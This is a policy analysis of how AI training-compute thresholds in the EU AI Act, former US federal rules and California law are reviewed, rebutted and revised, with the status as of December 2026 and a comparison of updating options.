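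In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, a study of 407 national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. This contradicts one reason many national security agencies avoid such numbers, which is the fear that leaders will mistake them for hard science and act rashly. But when participants made their own estimates, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. Publishing a forecast's probabilities may therefore make officials more careful, while asking untrained officials to supply the probabilities could increase their overconfidence.

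*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced that overconfidence. It also reports that most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct such errors.

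## The review record: how thresholds are challenged and changed

A forecast can change a compute threshold only if someone has the legal power to act on it. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or keep it and decide that it misclassifies a particular model. California's officials can only recommend that the legislature change the state's threshold. The US federal government has abandoned both instruments that used 10^26, along with the powers to revise them.

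### Changing the EU threshold

The Commission would change the threshold by a delegated act, an instrument for altering non-essential parts of an EU law without passing a new one. Under Article 51(3), as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe this as a power, but the word "shall" also makes it a duty once the Commission judges a change necessary. The Act sets no test for when a change is necessary. It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as relevant developments, but these can be reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions.

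Article 97 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts named by the member states.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Either body can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object to a delegated act, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. They can block the act but not amend it, so they could not change a proposed threshold of 10^26 to 3 × 10^25. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The AI Act granted that power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

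If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they grow by about half during a three-month wait and at least double during a six-month one. The Commission would therefore have to base the threshold on a forecast if it wanted the threshold to be current when it took effect.

The Act sets no deadline for these measures, and LexisNexis explains that the Commission can choose when to adopt them when the law sets no deadline. The Act schedules evaluations, but as adopted in 2024, it did not require any of them to address the compute threshold. Article 112 required the Commission to check every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. A report on the whole Act was due by August 2029 and every four years after that. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold each year, it would grow 256-fold between two such reports.

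### Correcting the result for a single model

A developer whose model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold can try to rebut the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. The developer submits its arguments with its notification and has to supply the evidence. The European Commission expects benchmark results, which can be forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, it sends the developer a draft decision and hears the developer's response. It gives reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

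The developer must meet the extra duties while it waits for the Commission's decision. If it wins, the duties end when it learns of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. It cannot win by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission's view is that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still poses a systemic risk and that the training is a way of managing that risk.

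Rebuttals could become more important as the most advanced models improve. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. The legal category therefore changes over time, while the compute threshold that triggers the presumption stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. That much compute would have put it among the largest models in the world in early 2023, but it is about 2 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The developer would have a good argument that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission has said it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold.

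If the Commission accepted most arguments of this kind, it would in effect raise the threshold without a delegated act, but slowly, because officials would have to examine every case.

The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. The developer can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. If a developer fails to report a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate that model too and fine the developer. The duties then date from when the model crossed the threshold.

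The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Act created. The panel must give its reasons and the supporting facts, but the Commission does not have to follow its advice. An alert would be most useful for a model that performs far better than its compute suggests, such as a distilled copy of a larger one. Designation usually comes too late for duties that should apply during training.

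### Revision powers in the United States

Under the 2023 executive order, the Secretary of Commerce could revise the reporting criteria after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Congress had no vote and there was no waiting period. This made revision much easier than in the EU, but a president could abolish the whole arrangement just as easily, as Trump did.

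The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 included an automatic adjustment to its threshold of 10^26 training operations. It exempted a model with unpublished weights, even one above the threshold, if the model was less powerful than the best one whose weights anyone could download. The reason for the exemption was that export controls do little good when foreign buyers can get something better for free. The effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. Days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, so there is no record of how well officials could have compared the models.

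California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency replace the 10^26 figure starting in January 2027. SB 53 only requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer need updating, and to report its recommendations to the legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can change the number, by passing another bill, and it is not required to respond to the recommendations.

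Under SB 53, the department must also take into account thresholds in federal law and international standards, and should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. Compute meets all three preferences well, while capability tests meet them poorly, so the review is likely to favour keeping a compute threshold of some kind. The department must also consider the scientific literature, which allows it to ask whether 10^26 still identifies the right models.

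### The Commission's guidelines

The July 2025 guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission has said it will enforce the Act according to the guidelines, so a developer who ignores them takes a risk.

The Commission could not use guidelines to change the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it could decide which computation counts towards it. A broad counting rule has much the same effect as a lower threshold. For example, a developer who uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the main training run and 2 × 10^24 on synthetic data is above the threshold under the guidelines, but would be below it if only the main run counted.

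The Commission did revise another number while preparing the guidelines. Its draft had used 10^22 FLOP to help identify general-purpose models. After a consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025, it raised the figure to 10^23. It explained in a footnote that several of the small models it had used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits and did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. The Commission also called compute an imperfect proxy and said it would keep looking for other criteria.

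This is a good example of a documented revision, with a published draft, outside comments, a new number and a reason for the change, all within three months. The revision was quick partly because the figure was in a non-binding document. The guidelines contain no comparable check of 10^25.

### The Joint Research Centre studies

The Commission obtained outside advice on the 10^25 threshold. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 external experts, who produced six studies. Erben and colleagues wrote the one on compute and recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators have limited capacity to evaluate them. They conceded that 10^25 might be reasonable if the aim was to cover a broader range of models.

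They proposed that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year, with advice from technical experts. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how fast training is becoming more efficient. Officials would have to allow for the largest training runs doubling in size in the six months between reviews. The authority would also publish projections of future thresholds so that developers could plan their training runs, which typically last two to six months.

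If evaluations kept showing little risk in the models covered, the authority would have a reason to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues regarded lowering it as a last resort because this would bring in many old models. They preferred other legal tools for smaller models that become dangerous. They also leaned towards having a permanent body assess the threshold continuously, because its staff would build expertise that an occasional committee lacks. They acknowledged that developers could then face unexpected changes, and suggested a minimum interval between changes, with an emergency procedure for breakthroughs.

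Their proposed six-month review cycle fits poorly with Article 97, under which Parliament and the Council can take six months to consider a delegated act. The Commission could reach a conclusion at each review but might not be able to put it into effect before the next one began. A yearly review would fit the procedure better, as would a single act that set out several increases in advance.

The study is also not an independent check on earlier arguments. Lennart Heim and Koessler wrote the main defence of compute thresholds, and Jaime Sevilla directs Epoch AI, whose database the study used. The four experts acknowledged that their advice could quickly become outdated, writing that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

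The study is also not official policy. It carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and the editors at the Joint Research Centre add that readers should not take the recommendations as theirs either. Since 2025, however, the Commission has had a detailed argument for changing the threshold.

A companion study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, examines reach, meaning how widely a model is used. Annex XIII already includes reach as a criterion, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A compute threshold would miss a model that was trained with little compute but spread the same error through thousands of companies. But reach can only supplement a compute threshold, because regulators cannot measure it before release.

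### The position in December 2026

In February 2026 the Commission appeared ready to act on the compute threshold. Its internal note listed a review of the threshold as a priority, but also listed work to postpone. According to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the postponed work included the criteria for designating a model "with systemic risk". LexisNexis noted that it was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting the postponed measures that year. Putting the threshold first is understandable, because one number is easier to change than a set of capability criteria. But the Commission would rely on those criteria to catch dangerous models below a higher threshold, so raising the threshold without them would be riskier.

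In April, experts and EU governments were urging an update to the threshold, but the Commission had still not committed to one. Bertuzzi described the threshold that month as an early test of whether the Act could adapt to the market and still be predictable. In May, the Commission described the threshold on a web page as "currently under review".

EU legislators then amended the Act. Parliament voted on the changes on 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union, and the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later, about eight months after the Commission proposed it. The main change postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards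 as one reason for the delay. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the regulation did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The regulation also appears to have left the compute threshold unchanged.

Enforcement of the rules for those models began on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information that the Commission's AI Office sent on 29 August. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other asked about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of the second set, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

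The second set could provide useful evidence about where the threshold should be if the recipients include developers of models just above 10^25 as well as the leading developers, because officials could then compare the risks at both ends of the range. Answers from the leading developers alone would provide little such evidence.

The scientific panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It does not appear to have issued a public alert about any model. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold, so 10^25 remains the legal figure. An act adopted in December could take effect between March and June 2027.

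### Options for updating a threshold

| Option | Case for it | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Developers know the rule years ahead and can notify regulators before training | It covers more and more models that are far from the frontier | Developers can rebut the presumption for weaker models |
| Periodic review | Officials can weigh caseload, capability and risk together | Developers may time training runs or announcements to suit the review | An emergency procedure lets officials act between reviews |
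| Automatic indexing | The threshold changes without a new political decision, and developers can calculate it in advance | The growth rate in the formula may be wrong | Officials can correct the formula at set intervals |
| Frontier-connected threshold | The number of models covered stays fairly steady | Developers cannot be sure where it will be when they plan a run | Officials can fix it for a year at a time, using the previous year's largest run |
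| Capability test | It measures something closer to danger | Results come too late for duties during training | Compute can trigger the early duties, and tests can decide the later ones |
| Company-size test | Accounts are easy to check, and large companies can bear the costs | A small company can build a dangerous model | Regulators can keep the power to designate such a model |

Some of the replies are stronger than others. The defence of a fixed number depends on how many rebuttals the Commission can process. It can examine each model if 20 a year are above the threshold but far from the frontier, but if there are 200, officials and developers will spend much of their time on models that nobody considers dangerous.

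Automatic indexing looks objective, but someone has to decide what the threshold should follow. Suppose the EU had indexed 10^25 from December 2023. If the formula had followed the growth of training compute at fourfold a year, the threshold would have reached this level by December 2026:

10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is higher than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run, so the threshold might have covered no known model. If the formula had instead kept capability constant, with efficiency improving threefold a year, the threshold would have fallen to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 1,700 times lower than under the first formula. A regulator that uses a formula still has to choose what it should track, and also commits to a forecast. A review every year or two would limit the damage from a wrong forecast, but indexing would then save less work.

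A frontier-connected threshold avoids the first error because it follows actual training runs, but it works only if officials know how large those runs are. One-tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute is 5 × 10^25, but if a developer had secretly completed a run of 3 × 10^27, the correct threshold would be 3 × 10^26. The Commission has better information than outsiders because developers must report their compute to two significant figures when they notify it. However, if the threshold were based on a single run, anyone could multiply the published number by ten and learn a company's confidential figure. Basing the threshold on several large runs, or on the general trend as Erben and colleagues suggest, would protect that information and make it harder for a single developer to move the threshold.

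The EU could use capability tests without passing a new law, because the article that lets the Commission change the compute threshold also lets it add benchmarks. The obstacle is that capabilities are hard to measure, as METR's difficulties with time horizons show. Tests are already good enough to help officials decide a rebuttal, where they can weigh many results together, but not to serve as an automatic trigger.

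The argument for basing thresholds on company size has become stronger as developers update their models more often. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to decide where one model ends and the next begins, which is a problem for any "model-focused" approach. A revenue test avoids this problem. But California's law still needs a compute figure alongside its revenue test, and a test based only on size would also cover large companies that train nothing near the frontier.

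### Why 10^25 is unchanged

The Commission does not appear to have published a comparison of the 10^25 threshold with current models or its reasons for leaving the threshold unchanged. It could be expected to publish both if it had kept the threshold on the evidence. In 2016, the National Academies committee gave such reasons for the social cost of carbon. The Commission's guidelines apply the threshold without testing it, and the study by Erben and colleagues tests it but recommends a different one. The February note and the May web page indicate that a review was planned or under way, but neither contains a finding.

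The threshold has therefore stayed in place mainly because nobody has completed the process of changing it. Since August the Commission has also been able to enforce duties that depend on the threshold, which amounts to a tacit re-endorsement but is not evidence that 10^25 is still the right number.

There are reasonable grounds for waiting. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, and the first answers to its requests may change its view of which models need attention. People also disagree about whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Any of these could explain the delay, but the Commission has not publicly cited them.

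The Commission could settle whether to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP by publishing how many models developers have notified, how many rebuttals it has accepted, and what evaluations have found for models between those two values. If most developers in that range had won their rebuttals, the Commission would find it hard to justify keeping the threshold at 10^25. If the evaluations had found serious risks there, it would have its first published evidence against raising the threshold.
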